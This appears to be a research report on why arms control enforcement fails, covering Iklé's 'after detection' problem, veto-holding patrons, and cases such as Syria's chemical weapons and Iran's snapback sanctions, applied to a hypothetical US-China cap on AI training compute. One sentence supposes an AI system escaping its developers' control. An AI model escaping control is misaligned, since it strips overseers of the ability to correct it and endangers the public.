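# Why arms control enforcement fails, and whether it would fail the same way for AI

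## What does it take to enforce an arms control agreement?

An arms control agreement is a promise between states to limit, ban or disclose certain weapons, or the activities that produce them. Some bind two countries, as the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 bound the United States and the Soviet Union. Others cover most of the world, including the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997. Many states keep these promises without trouble. Roberts (2001) concluded in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* that others signed intending to cheat, based on the record of the previous forty years.

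A court can enforce a contract between companies, but no supreme authority above states has the power to punish a broken treaty, as Dunworth (2019) points out in *Compliance and Enforcement in WMD-Related Treaties*. Negotiators therefore have to work out new arrangements for verification and enforcement in each agreement. Verification means gathering and judging information on whether a party is keeping the agreement. Enforcement is what the other parties do after they find a violation, to restore compliance or penalize the violator.

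Dunworth defines enforcement more broadly and counts legal and technical help for struggling states as a soft form of it. Such help is useful when a government wants to comply but lacks the staff or laws, not when it wants the forbidden weapon.

### "After detection—what?"

In January 1961, while Washington and Moscow were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, *Foreign Affairs* published an article by the American strategist Fred Charles Iklé. The public argument was mostly about whether anyone could detect a secret Soviet explosion, which Iklé thought was half the problem. He had already argued in a RAND Corporation memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, that the risk of detection will not deter a violator who expects to gain more than he loses by being caught (Iklé 1960). In the article, he added that a government planning to cheat will study how to "discourage, circumvent,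 or absorb our reaction", and that the other parties should study this as closely as they study its hiding places.

Iklé sorted the possible reactions to a violation into four kinds: the anger of world opinion, the political response of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without the agreement, and measures that go beyond restoration. He expected little of world opinion, because people soon forget. He thought economic and political sanctions would affect cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and he doubted that governments could keep them up, since the injured country might not want to endanger its other policies over an evasion that had already succeeded.

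That left military responses, which Iklé divided into restorative and punitive measures, his most lasting distinction. Restorative measures only cancel the violator's gain: if he tests, you test. Punitive measures leave him worse off than if he had kept his word, for instance because the injured side stops negotiating and starts a large arms build-up. A violator who fears only restoration is playing what Iklé called a game of "heads you lose, tails we're even". Punishment deters better but is more burdensome, including for the punisher, who faces what Iklé called a "double sacrifice": a heavier defence budget and the danger of a faster arms race.

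Iklé meant the title as a practical question, but opponents of arms control have often quoted it as a rhetorical one, to argue that agreements between enemies are worthless. Iklé later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the office then responsible for such agreements.

### From violation to penalty

To enforce an arms control agreement, someone must detect a possible violation, judge that it breaks the agreement, decide on a response, and impose it. This is hard in large part because different people do each of these jobs.

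Detection begins with intelligence services, which use satellites, radars and other remote sensors that diplomats call "national technical means". Few states can afford a full set. Some big multilateral treaties also use inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert material from reactors and fuel plants into bombs. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) collects declarations about chemical stocks and factories and inspects them. A CWC member may also request a challenge inspection of a site where it suspects another member of cheating. The BWC has no inspectorate.

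Inspectors report what they find, but governments decide whether it amounts to a breach. At the IAEA, the decision goes to a board of 35 member states, and at the OPCW, to an executive council of 41. The diplomats on these bodies vote on instructions from their governments. Courts play little part. The CWC allows a dispute over its interpretation to go to the International Court of Justice only "by mutual consent". Dunworth thinks this condition makes the clause useless, and no state had used the clause when she wrote. When the Marshall Islands sued the nuclear-armed states for failing to negotiate disarmament, the Court declined to hear the case.

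A treaty between two countries does not even have a board. In 1972 the Americans and Soviets created the Standing Consultative Commission, where each could raise complaints about the other. Caspar Weinberger, Ronald Reagan's defence secretary, called it "a diplomatic carpet under which Soviet violations have been continuously swept".

The United Nations Security Council usually decides what to do about a serious case. Some treaties expressly assign it that role; under Article VI of the BWC, any party may take a complaint there. Even where a treaty gives it no role, the Council can take up a violation that threatens international peace. It can order sanctions that bind every UN member, and it can authorise force. Either step needs nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members: Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States. Any of the five can therefore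 block action against an ally or itself. In 1992 the five declared that they would treat the spread of weapons of mass destruction as a threat to the peace, and hopes for the Council were high. Nine years later Roberts judged that it had failed to find the consensus it needed on Iraq and, to a lesser extent, on North Korea.

Imposing the penalty then falls to individual states again. The Council has no customs officers or bank regulators, so its members' governments stop the ships and freeze the accounts, and their companies lose the business. States can also act without the Council, through their own sanctions or through countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts taken in response to another state's breach. The standard example comes from aviation. The United States believed France had broken an air services agreement and responded by refusing to let French aircraft land. In 1978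 an arbitral tribunal held that the United States was entitled to do so.

Dunworth doubts that the right to take countermeasures carries over fully to arms control. International law forbids countermeasures that amount to reprisals against people protected by humanitarian rules, which arguably prevents a state from suspending a ban on using chemical weapons. Countermeasures are also hard to defend politically when no credible outsider has confirmed the breach.

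### What treaty law allows

Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets the general rule on broken treaties. It applies to material breaches, such as hiding a weapons factory, but not to lesser violations, such as filing a report late. A material breach is an unlawful repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its purpose.

If a treaty has two parties, the injured party may suspend or end it. If it has many, the others may suspend or end it by unanimous agreement, either with the violator alone or among all parties. Without unanimity, a state may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator if the breach specially affects it. It may suspend its obligations to all parties only if the treaty is of such a kind that one party's material breach "radically changes the position of every party". The drafters wrote that clause with disarmament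 treaties in mind, but Dunworth thinks the threshold is so high that states would find the clause difficult to rely on.

Most arms control treaties also have a withdrawal clause, which lets a party leave after a set notice period, whether or not anyone has cheated.

In Iklé's terms, all of this is restorative at best. Article 60 only frees the injured state from its own promise, and for some treaties that freedom is of little use. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969 because it saw little value in them, and as Roberts observes, it was not going to respond to Russian violations of the BWC by building them again. Any punishment has to come from the Security Council or from states willing to bear the burden themselves.

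### The arithmetic of cheating

Invented numbers make Iklé's argument easier to examine. Suppose that a government gains 10 units from cheating and keeps them even if punished, that a full penalty would do it 40 units of harm, and that the other parties have a 90% chance of detecting the cheating. Whether the penalty deters cheating then depends on how often anyone punishes a detected violation.

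If the punishment rate is 50%, the expected penalty is 0.9 × 0.5 × 40 = 18, which exceeds the gain of 10, so cheating loses 8 on average. If the rate is 20%, the expected penalty drops to 0.9 × 0.2 × 40 = 7.2 and cheating gains 2.8, even though the treaty, the inspectors and the threatened penalty are the same. Cheating breaks even at a punishment rate of about 28%.

Better inspection does little for the weaker regime. Even with perfect detection, punishing one violation in five gives an expected penalty of 8, which is still less than the gain. A regime that detects only 60% of violations but punishes half of those has an expected penalty of 12, which is enough to deter. Iklé's complaint about the test-ban debate was that negotiators were working on detection, the 90% in this example.

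The punishment rate is the product of three probabilities, because a detected violation must still pass through judgment, decision and imposition. If each step has an 80% chance of going through once the one before it has, about 51% of detected violations end in a penalty. At 60% each, under 22% do, which puts the regime below break-even. Three moderately reluctant bodies in a row are enough to cause this, even if none of them is especially weak or corrupt.

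Now replace the penalty with a restorative response, one that cancels the gain of 10 and does nothing more. If the other parties answer half the violations they detect, the cheater loses his gain 45% of the time and keeps it the other 55%, for an average profit of 5.5. If they answer every one, he still averages 1. Only certain detection followed by a certain response brings the figure down to zero, and nothing brings it below. (A secret programme costs something to run, so in practice a very cautious government might still be put off.)

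Real governments cannot put such numbers on a weapons programme. They act on what they expect, which may be wrong in either direction, and Iklé's adventurous violator may take risks that a cautious one would refuse. Other governments choose the punishment rate case by case, so the treaty does not fix it. The violator works to lower it by dividing those governments, stalling, or getting the weapon quickly enough that punishment becomes dangerous. Countries outside the violator's region may also care little. Roberts noticed that Middle Eastern members of the NPT took little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian members took little interest in Iraq's.

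### Do states need the threat?

The managerial view starts from a different premise, that states usually intend to keep the treaties they sign. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, American lawyers with government experience, made this case in a 1993 article and in their book *The New Sovereignty* (1995). They argued that states have negotiated the terms themselves and that constantly reconsidering whether to comply would be tedious. When states do lapse, the Chayeses thought, it is mostly because the text is ambiguous, the state lacks the money or administrative capacity to do what it promised, or the change takes longer than the treaty allowed. Sanctions are a poor remedy for these problems because they are expensive, governments use them rarely and selectively, and they don't help a ministry count its stocks. The Chayeses instead recommended reporting, reviews, technical help and patient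 argument.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 with "Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" They accepted that compliance was generally high and enforcement rare, but argued that this was because states mostly sign treaties that require little change from them. They called a treaty deep if it moves states far from what they would have done without it, which gives them more reason to cheat. In the numbers above, a shallow treaty might put the gain from cheating at 3, so even the feeble regime, with its expected penalty of 7.2, would hold. A deep treaty might put the gain at 25, and then even the stronger regime, with its expected penalty of 18, would fail. On this enforcement view, a good record under shallow agreements is very little evidence of how a deep one would fare without penalties.

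A weakness of their argument is that a treaty's depth depends on what states would have done without it, which nobody can observe. A sceptic can therefore always call a treaty shallow because everyone obeyed it.

Dunworth describes a similar division, between "rational actor" theories, on which states comply only when it directly serves them, and "normative" ones, which give weight to reputation, long-term interest and the habits of officials. She thinks the designers of weapons treaties have been slow to learn from fields such as environmental law, where procedures assume that states want to comply. That assumption is sound for most members of most weapons treaties, since the great majority never had or wanted the weapons, but it does not help much with the few that have or want them. Roberts also distinguishes willing states from unwilling ones, and the cases that have damaged arms control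 come from the unwilling.

Seven of these cases recur in arguments about enforcement.

| Case | Violation and response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, BWC | Joined in 1975 and kept a secret weapons programme; President Yeltsin admitted it in 1992 | No penalty; talks with the United States and Britain lapsed with doubts unsettled |
| Soviet Union, Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | US intelligence found a forbidden radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983 | Moscow admitted the breach in 1989 and dismantled the radar |
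| Iraq, NPT and UN disarmament orders | Inspectors uncovered hidden programmes from 1991 and left in 1998 | US-led invasion in 2003, which found no active programmes |
| North Korea, NPT | IAEA samples contradicted its declaration in 1992; a deal in 1994 froze its plutonium production | Announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006 |
| Iran, NPT safeguards | IAEA board found non-compliance in 2005; a deal in 2015 capped enrichment; the United States left it in 2018 | UN sanctions returned in September 2025 |
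| Syria, CWC | Joined in 2013 after a sarin attack; investigators blamed its forces for later attacks | Russian vetoes blocked UN sanctions; the OPCW suspended its vote in 2021 |
| Russia, INF Treaty | The United States accused it in 2014 of testing a banned missile | The United States left the treaty in 2019 |

Detection eventually succeeded in all seven cases, though US allies and rivals did not always accept the evidence at the time. In 2001, when the Iraqi and North Korean cases were still unresolved, Roberts found few examples of restored compliance that did not depend on a change of regime. The Krasnoyarsk radar comes closest, though the Soviet leader who gave way was a reformer, Mikhail Gorbachev.

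### An AI agreement to test against the record

No treaty limits the development of advanced artificial intelligence, so this report compares these cases with a hypothetical one, the reference AI agreement. Under it, the United States and China would agree to declare, monitor and cap AI training runs above a compute threshold. A training run is the long computation that produces a new AI model. Compute is the computing power it uses, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chips. The agreement would not limit runs below the threshold.

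The published design closest to the reference agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that considers premature superintelligent AI a threat to human survival. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) proposed a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict the scale of training and some kinds of research. Their proposal centres on verification because the parties would not trust each other. The reference agreement is narrower because it has only two parties and does not restrict research.

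A treaty capping AI training runs would still be deep in Downs and his co-authors' sense, since it would limit something both governments are racing to build. The Chayeses' worry about ambiguity would also apply, because somebody would have to define a single training run. Either government could veto enforcement by the Security Council. If one cheated, Article 60 would entitle the other to resume its own large runs, but this restorative response would let the cheater keep whatever lead it had gained.

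As of the end of November 2026, the United States and China are still at the stage of talks on AI. These go back to the May 2026 Beijing summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. The Chinese government announced the talks as a formal result of the summit, while Washington at first issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Preparatory talks in September produced a proposal for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, which *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) described as progress despite deep mistrust. Later that month, the governments agreed on a channel for handling such incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*) and on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that the White House said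 would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

The dialogue's aims are modest. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, before Trump's trip to Shenzhen in November, his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, listed them as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in control, and having a direct line for serious incidents. The list does not include verification or enforcement, and there is no cap to verify or enforce.

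The Shenzhen meeting of 19 November added two vague announcements about AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans must be involved in any major military action that uses AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included this, and according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would contain, when negotiations would start or how they would apply. In Shenzhen he had also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation"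 of the technology.

The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips, and on 16 November it tightened the rules on renting them remotely. These restrictions are export policy and don't punish China for breaking a promise. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) made clear in its account of the summit that Beijing objects to them.

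A warning arrangement of the sort the two governments have discussed may be worth having for its own sake. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* defends one in which both sides keep building AI but accept limited monitoring so that neither is surprised, and admits that this is a weaker bargain than a cap. American, Chinese and other researchers have begun to work together on how either bargain might be checked. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses three approaches to verifying AI commitments, which is the first half of Iklé's problem, and warns that the mechanisms "vary in maturity" and still need testing.

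## Why do great powers shield states that break the rules?

A state that inspectors have caught breaking the rules can still escape a penalty if a powerful patron protects it. Wunderlich, Müller and Jakob (2021), in *WMD Compliance and Enforcement in a Changing Global Context*, compared eight states that had broken their safeguards agreements with the IAEA since 1974. Romania and Libya confessed, and South Korea and Egypt cooperated over small amounts of unreported nuclear material. Iraq, North Korea, Syria and Iran resisted. Russia protected Syria from having to explain a reactor that Israel had bombed in 2007, and China accepted some sanctions on North Korea but objected to harsher ones. Wunderlich and colleagues concluded that enforcement of the nuclear rules fails unless the great powers show at least some common resolve.

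North Korea could also have retaliated against any attack, so its case alone cannot show how much China's protection mattered. Syria is a better test because it could not threaten the great powers.

### What the patron gains

A great power may shield a state that breaks the rules because it has other interests at stake, even if it doesn't approve of the weapons. Russia had a naval base on the Syrian coast, and from 2015 its air force fought for President Bashar al-Assad. China has reason to fear that the collapse of the North Korean government would send refugees over its border and bring American troops up to it. In the 1990s, some permanent members of the Security Council wanted to resume the oil trade with Iraq and, according to Roberts, put that ahead of eliminating Iraq's weapons.

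Resentment of the United States also played a part. Roberts thought that Russia, then in retreat, defined its role partly by frustrating American goals, and that China's long experience of foreign interference made it reluctant to interfere in others' affairs. American officials added to the resentment when they hinted that sanctions on Iraq would stay until Saddam Hussein fell, even if inspectors declared the country free of banned weapons. Governments that suspect a penalty is meant to bring regime change have a respectable reason to oppose it, and the violator has less reason to comply.

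Patrons may also have violations of their own to hide, and a government in that position has little to gain from stronger inspections. Roberts noted that doubts about Russia's compliance with the chemical and biological weapons conventions, and about China's record on biological weapons and nuclear exports, weakened both countries as enforcers.

### How a patron blocks a penalty

The simplest way to shield a state is to veto a Security Council resolution, and the threat of a veto is often enough to weaken a resolution before the vote. Treaty bodies have no vetoes, so a great power needs other members to help it block a decision there. The OPCW's executive council can act on important matters only if two-thirds of its 41 members, or 28, agree. Fourteen members can therefore stop a decision by abstaining, without defending the violator. A great power can also lose its seat on such a body, as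 Russia did in 2023 when it failed to win re-election to the OPCW council.

A violator can protect itself in a body that works by consensus. The NPT's review conferences adopt their final documents this way. In 2010, three serious cases were open, against North Korea, Syria and Iran, but the final document criticised only North Korea, which did not attend.

A patron can also argue that the inspectors had no right to investigate or that their findings are biased, which gives undecided governments a reason to abstain. *Assessing Compliance with Arms Control Treaties* (2007), a report from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, lists allies on the Security Council among the factors that make it harder even to decide whether a country has cheated.

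Finally, a patron can vote for sanctions and then not enforce them at home. If its customs service stops searching lorries, the sanctioned state can get much of the protection a veto would give it, with less publicity.

### Syria's chemical weapons

In August 2013 an attack with sarin, a nerve agent, killed more than 1,000 people in Eastern Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. Western governments threatened military strikes. Under American and Russian pressure, Syria agreed to join the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) and give up its declared arsenal, which averted the strikes (The National, *Syria regains voting rights at UN chemical weapons watchdog*, 2026).

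The Security Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2118 and warned that it would impose measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the part that covers sanctions and force, if Syria did not comply. But any such measure needed a new vote, which Russia could veto.

The removal went well. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and an international operation coordinated by the OPCW destroyed them. Ships carried the most dangerous ones abroad in 2014. By then inspectors had found gaps in Syria's declaration, and there were reports of new attacks, many of them with chlorine. The OPCW set up one team to question Syria about its declaration and another to establish whether attacks had taken place, but neither had the job of naming the attackers.

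In 2015 the UN Security Council, with Russia's agreement, created a joint UN-OPCW investigation to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. It eventually blamed the Syrian army for four attacks and the Islamic State group for two. In February 2017, after the investigation's early findings, Russia and China vetoed sanctions on Syria. That October Russia vetoed a renewal of the investigation's mandate, two days before the investigators blamed Syria for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Two more Russian vetoes in November ended the investigation.

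The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base after the chemical attack on Khan Shaykhun, and in 2018 it struck Syria again, with Britain and France, after another chemical attack. Wunderlich and colleagues criticise the allies for striking before OPCW investigators had confirmed the chemical attacks, which did little to support the organisation's authority.

Supporters of an investigation then bypassed the Security Council. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted to create a team to identify attackers inside the organisation's secretariat, where Russia had no veto. Russia and Syria said the CWC gave the organisation no such power. In April 2020 the team found the Syrian air force responsible for three attacks in March 2017 on the village of Ltamenah.

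A year later the OPCW suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time it had done so to any member. Asharq Al-Awsat reported that 87 members voted in favour, 15 voted against, including Russia, China and Iran, and 34 abstained. Another 57 did not vote. The suspension came four years after the Ltamenah attacks and nearly eight after Ghouta. It did Syria very little harm, since Assad kept his ally and, as became clear later, part of his arsenal.

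Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors in. In May 2026 the OPCW announced that it had found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets, according to Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). Assad's government had declared 26 sites, but the OPCW had reason to believe there were about 100 more. In August its inspectors watched Syria destroy 42 aerial bombs, the first verified destruction on Syrian soil since 2014. Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog* reports that the new government is holding 18 suspects, including senior officers, for trial.

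On 9 July 2026 the OPCW council gave Syria its vote back by consensus, on a proposal from Qatar that 66 other states co-sponsored, according to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*. The OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) recalls that the 2021 suspension was supposed to last until the director-general reported that Syria had completed a list of required measures. That work was still unfinished in July, so the council instead cited a "significant change in circumstances". In late November, Syrian delegates were still asking for a timetable to finish inspections and destruction, Arab News reported in *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting*.

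Syria therefore fits the pattern Roberts saw in 2001, in which compliance mostly returned when a new regime took power. But the OPCW's reports, which a Security Council veto could not erase, gave the new government and its prosecutors a record to work from.

### The end of the North Korea panel

Russia stopped an investigation in Syria by refusing to renew it, and later did the same to the panel of experts monitoring sanctions on North Korea. The Security Council had tightened these sanctions as North Korea carried out a series of nuclear tests, and created the panel in 2009 to track how well states applied them. The panel documented smuggled oil and coal, often transferred between ships at sea, and named the companies and vessels involved.

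The UN sanctions on North Korea had no expiry date, but the mandate of the panel that monitored them ran for about a year at a time. In March 2024 thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members voted to extend it. China abstained and Russia vetoed the extension, and the panel closed at the end of April. Russia had wanted the Council to put an end date on the sanctions. It also had a more immediate interest in closing the panel, which had been examining Russia's arms trade with North Korea. The United States and its allies were accusing Russia of buying North Korean shells and missiles for its war in Ukraine, in breach of sanctions it had voted for.

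In October 2024 the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to replace the UN panel. Its first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. No veto can close the team, but it is not a UN body and its members are all American allies or close partners, so Russia can dismiss its findings more easily than those of the panel, which included Russian and Chinese experts. The sanctions formally remain in force, but nobody at the UN investigates breaches full-time.

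### Snapback and Iran

A permanent member of the Security Council can normally shield an ally by vetoing sanctions. Under snapback, once a state is accused of breaking its commitments, sanctions that had been lifted return unless the Council votes to keep them lifted, and a permanent member that wants them back can veto that resolution.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lifted UN sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear work. Its negotiators designed Resolution 2231 so that a veto could not stop the sanctions from returning. If a participant reported serious non-performance, the Security Council had 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. Otherwise, six earlier sanctions resolutions would take effect again. This option would expire in October 2025. Wunderlich and colleagues note that the deal also had a dispute process in which Western parties held a majority.

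The United States tried to use snapback in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members did not support it, most of them because they thought a state that had left the deal could no longer claim a participant's rights. The Council took no action, and other governments continued to treat the sanctions as lifted.

Britain, France and Germany had stayed in the deal, so they had a stronger claim when they gave notice on 28 August 2025. By then Iran held a large stock of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, and had restricted inspections after Israeli and American air strikes in June. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won four of the nine votes it needed. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month delay, which also got four. The sanctions returned at the end of the month without any Western government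 casting a veto.

Russia and China refused to recognise the return of UN sanctions on Iran. They said the Europeans had broken the nuclear deal themselves and skipped its dispute process, so their notice to restore the sanctions was void. In October, Russia, China and Iran declared that Resolution 2231 had expired. Governments therefore disagreed about whether Iran was under UN sanctions. China's refusal matters more than most countries' would because it buys most of Iran's exported oil.

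Snapback secured the decision to reimpose UN sanctions on Iran, but it could not make a patron enforce them. It is hard to measure how much they hurt Iran, because severe American sanctions had been in force since 2018.

### The inspections nobody requests

The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention also tried to limit what a patron could do. A member may not refuse a challenge inspection, even at short notice. The executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members, 31 of 41, vote to do so within 12 hours, and a patron would find it very hard to gather that many votes. Yet as far as the public record shows, no member has requested a challenge inspection since the convention came into force in 1997.

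*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, draws lessons for AI from a database of 33 arms control treaties. They write that formal challenge inspections have historically gone unused when the violator has a great-power patron, and propose automatic triggers so that no state has to make the accusation. They give no figures for the historical claim. The Chemical Weapons Convention can't supply them, because its members have not used challenge inspections against states without a patron either, and any explanation has to account for both groups.

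The risk to the accuser may be a better explanation. Ralf Trapp, a chemical weapons specialist whom Wunderlich and colleagues cite, thinks members feared that using the existing procedures over Syria carried "excessive political risks". An inspection that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser and clears the suspect, and a patron adds to the risk because it will exploit an unclear result. Syria is also a weak test here, because the 2013 deal already allowed the OPCW to inspect sites that other members named.

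Britain faced the same choice with a great power in 2018, when it blamed Russia for poisoning a former spy, Sergei Skripal, and his daughter in Salisbury with a novichok nerve agent. It asked the OPCW to help identify the poison, but did not request a challenge inspection in Russia. In 2019 the CWC's members, including Russia, agreed to add several novichok chemicals to the treaty's list of most strictly controlled chemicals, though they still disagreed about who was responsible for the poisoning.

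### When the United States was the patron

Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran in the 1980s, although it had joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans their use in war. Starting in 1984, UN investigators confirmed chemical attacks. The Reagan administration condemned them in public, but it did not want Iran to win the war, so it restored diplomatic relations with Iraq that year and gave it military intelligence. In 1988 Iraqi forces gassed Kurdish civilians, most notoriously at Halabja. The US Senate passed a bill for heavy sanctions, but the administration opposed it and it never became law.

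The United States has also protected states by tolerating nuclear programmes outside the treaties, such as Pakistan's in the 1980s. Its role is harder to judge in the IAEA board's decisions not to refer South Korea and Egypt, both American partners, to the Security Council over their unreported nuclear work. The quantities of material were small and both governments cooperated, which is enough to explain the decisions without American protection. Even so, governments that distrust Washington can point to such decisions when it demands strictness towards Iran.

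In 2004, the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, asked the IAEA to close its file on Iran. Wunderlich and colleagues link this kind of solidarity partly to anger that the nuclear powers had not disarmed. A great power that wants other countries to abstain from a vote against a state it protects can appeal to that anger.

### An AI violator with a veto

The most likely violators of the reference AI agreement are its two parties, China and the United States, and each can veto Security Council action against itself. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on settling it peacefully, but not from votes on sanctions or force. Since 2022 the General Assembly has met to debate each veto, but it cannot overturn one. If either party cheated, it would need no patron to shield it, so the other would have to enforce the agreement.

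Their treaty commission would offer little help, since it would probably work by consensus, as did the one under New START, the 2010 treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons. Russia barred inspections in August 2022, the United States formally accused it of non-compliance in January 2023, and Russia suspended its participation the next month. The United States then revoked Russian inspectors' visas. Both governments said they would still observe the limits on warheads, but neither could carry out inspections on the other's territory any longer. The American response was restorative in Iklé's sense, and it left the treaty with less verification than before.

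Requiring consensus could weaken an agreement even without an open violation. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a set of case studies meant to inform AI agreements, describes accusations that Russia blocked updates to the export control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates exports of arms and dual-use goods. An AI cap would need frequent updates as developers learn to get more from each unit of compute, and a party that preferred an outdated cap could block them.

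In the treaties Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied, bilateral agreements relied on the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time. The researchers favour a neutral inspectorate for an AI treaty with many members, partly because its findings are harder to dismiss as political. Russia's treatment of the OPCW suggests that neutrality would help only modestly against a determined great power, although neutral findings did help persuade 87 governments to vote against Syria.

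A two-party agreement does have an advantage, since one government judges the evidence, chooses the penalty and imposes it. In the invented example from the first section, three separate bodies, each 60% likely to act, punished under 22% of detected violations. A single government that is 60% likely to act punishes 60% of them, which raises the expected penalty to 0.9 × 0.6 × 40 = 21.6, well above the gain of 10 from cheating. But if the violator's size and power to retaliate cut the penalty's harm from 40 units to 15, the expected penalty falls to 8.1, which is less than the gain.

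### Could a smaller state shelter the work?

A government or company that wanted to evade the cap might also train its models abroad. The host would need a lot of electricity, tens of thousands of advanced chips and a patron to keep it supplied. The United Arab Emirates has the power and the money, and in 2025 it agreed with Washington to build a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi for American companies. Malaysia has a large data centre industry whose customers include Chinese companies. Neither country would break any existing agreement by hosting a large training run. Britain and France have their own AI developers and would not need a patron at the Security Council because they have vetoes.

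The wording of the reference agreement would determine whether such a run broke it. If the cap covered only runs on American and Chinese territory, an American company could legally train a larger model in Abu Dhabi, as could a Chinese company in Malaysia. If the cap covered the two countries' companies wherever they worked, the same run would be a violation by the United States or China itself.

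A host like the Emirates would also depend on its patron for AI much more than Syria depended on Russia for chemical weapons. Assad's chemists could make sarin themselves, but the Emirates cannot make advanced AI chips, and Washington could cut off the supply. An American president could hardly deny having influence over what happened in Abu Dhabi, so the other party might reasonably hold Washington responsible.

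### Would a patron protect a danger to itself?

Chlorine dropped on Syrian towns posed little risk to Russia. An AI system that escaped its developers' control, or that helped terrorists make a pathogen, could hurt people in the patron's country too. If leaders in Washington and Beijing believed this, either government might stop a client state's dangerous training run to protect itself. The Security Council rests on a similar premise, according to Roberts, that the permanent members' interests will align when a threat is dire enough.

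North Korea's case suggests that a patron changes its behaviour when its client's violations harm it, though only up to a point. North Korea's nuclear weapons are bad for China because they give South Korea and Japan reasons to arm and the United States reasons to keep its forces in the region. China voted for tougher sanctions as the North's tests continued, up to 2017, but it resisted any that might have brought down the government, apparently because it feared a collapse more than a nuclear-armed neighbour.

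The argument is strongest for accidents. It is weaker when the danger is that a client's model will give its owner a military or commercial lead, because a patron who expects to share that lead has a reason to protect the work. Leaders might also accept the general warning about advanced AI and still think their own side's projects are the safe ones.

A patron would be even less likely to restrain a client that broke an AI training cap, because the violation could become public later. Seismographs around the world detected each North Korean nuclear test, which forced Beijing to respond in public. A training run over the cap might produce no public event until the model was finished, and by then the patron could already be using it.

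## When is evidence of a violation good enough to act on?

Denying that a violation has been proved is politically easier than voting against a penalty, and even governments with no client state to protect can do it. How easily they get away with it depends largely on the accuser's evidence. Any competent laboratory can check technical evidence, such as a chemical sample or a seismograph trace, if nobody has tampered with it. Intelligence, such as an intercepted call or an agent's report, may reveal intentions that no sample can, but the government holding it usually can't publish it without losing the source. Many states must rely on treaty bodies to monitor agreements for them, as the Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* notes, and a finding by an impartial body carries most weight with these states.

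### Yellow rain

On 13 September 1981 Alexander Haig, the US secretary of state, announced in Berlin that the United States had physical evidence of toxin warfare in Southeast Asia. He accused the Soviet Union of supplying its allies in Laos and Vietnam with mycotoxins, poisons made by moulds. If he was right, the Soviet Union had broken both the 1925 Geneva Protocol and the BWC.

Most of the reported victims were Hmong, a highland people whom the CIA had recruited to fight the communists in Laos. Refugees in Thai camps described aircraft spraying a yellow liquid that pattered on roofs like rain and made people blister, vomit blood and die. Two State Department reports in 1982 listed about 400 attacks since 1975, according to *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008).

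When Haig spoke, his only physical evidence was one sample of leaf and stem from Cambodia. A University of Minnesota laboratory had found three trichothecenes, which are poisons made by moulds, in the sample, and no other laboratory had checked the result. Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson (1987), in *Yellow Rain*, used declassified papers to trace how the finding reached the speech. Army intelligence staff thought it "ill-advised" to release the finding without further tests. Richard Burt, a senior State Department official, advised Haig to withhold it from the press for a few days to secure "the maximum impact from this issue". A doctor from the department had already examined patients from the area where the sample supposedly originated and blamed malaria, other natural diseases and possibly battle fatigue.

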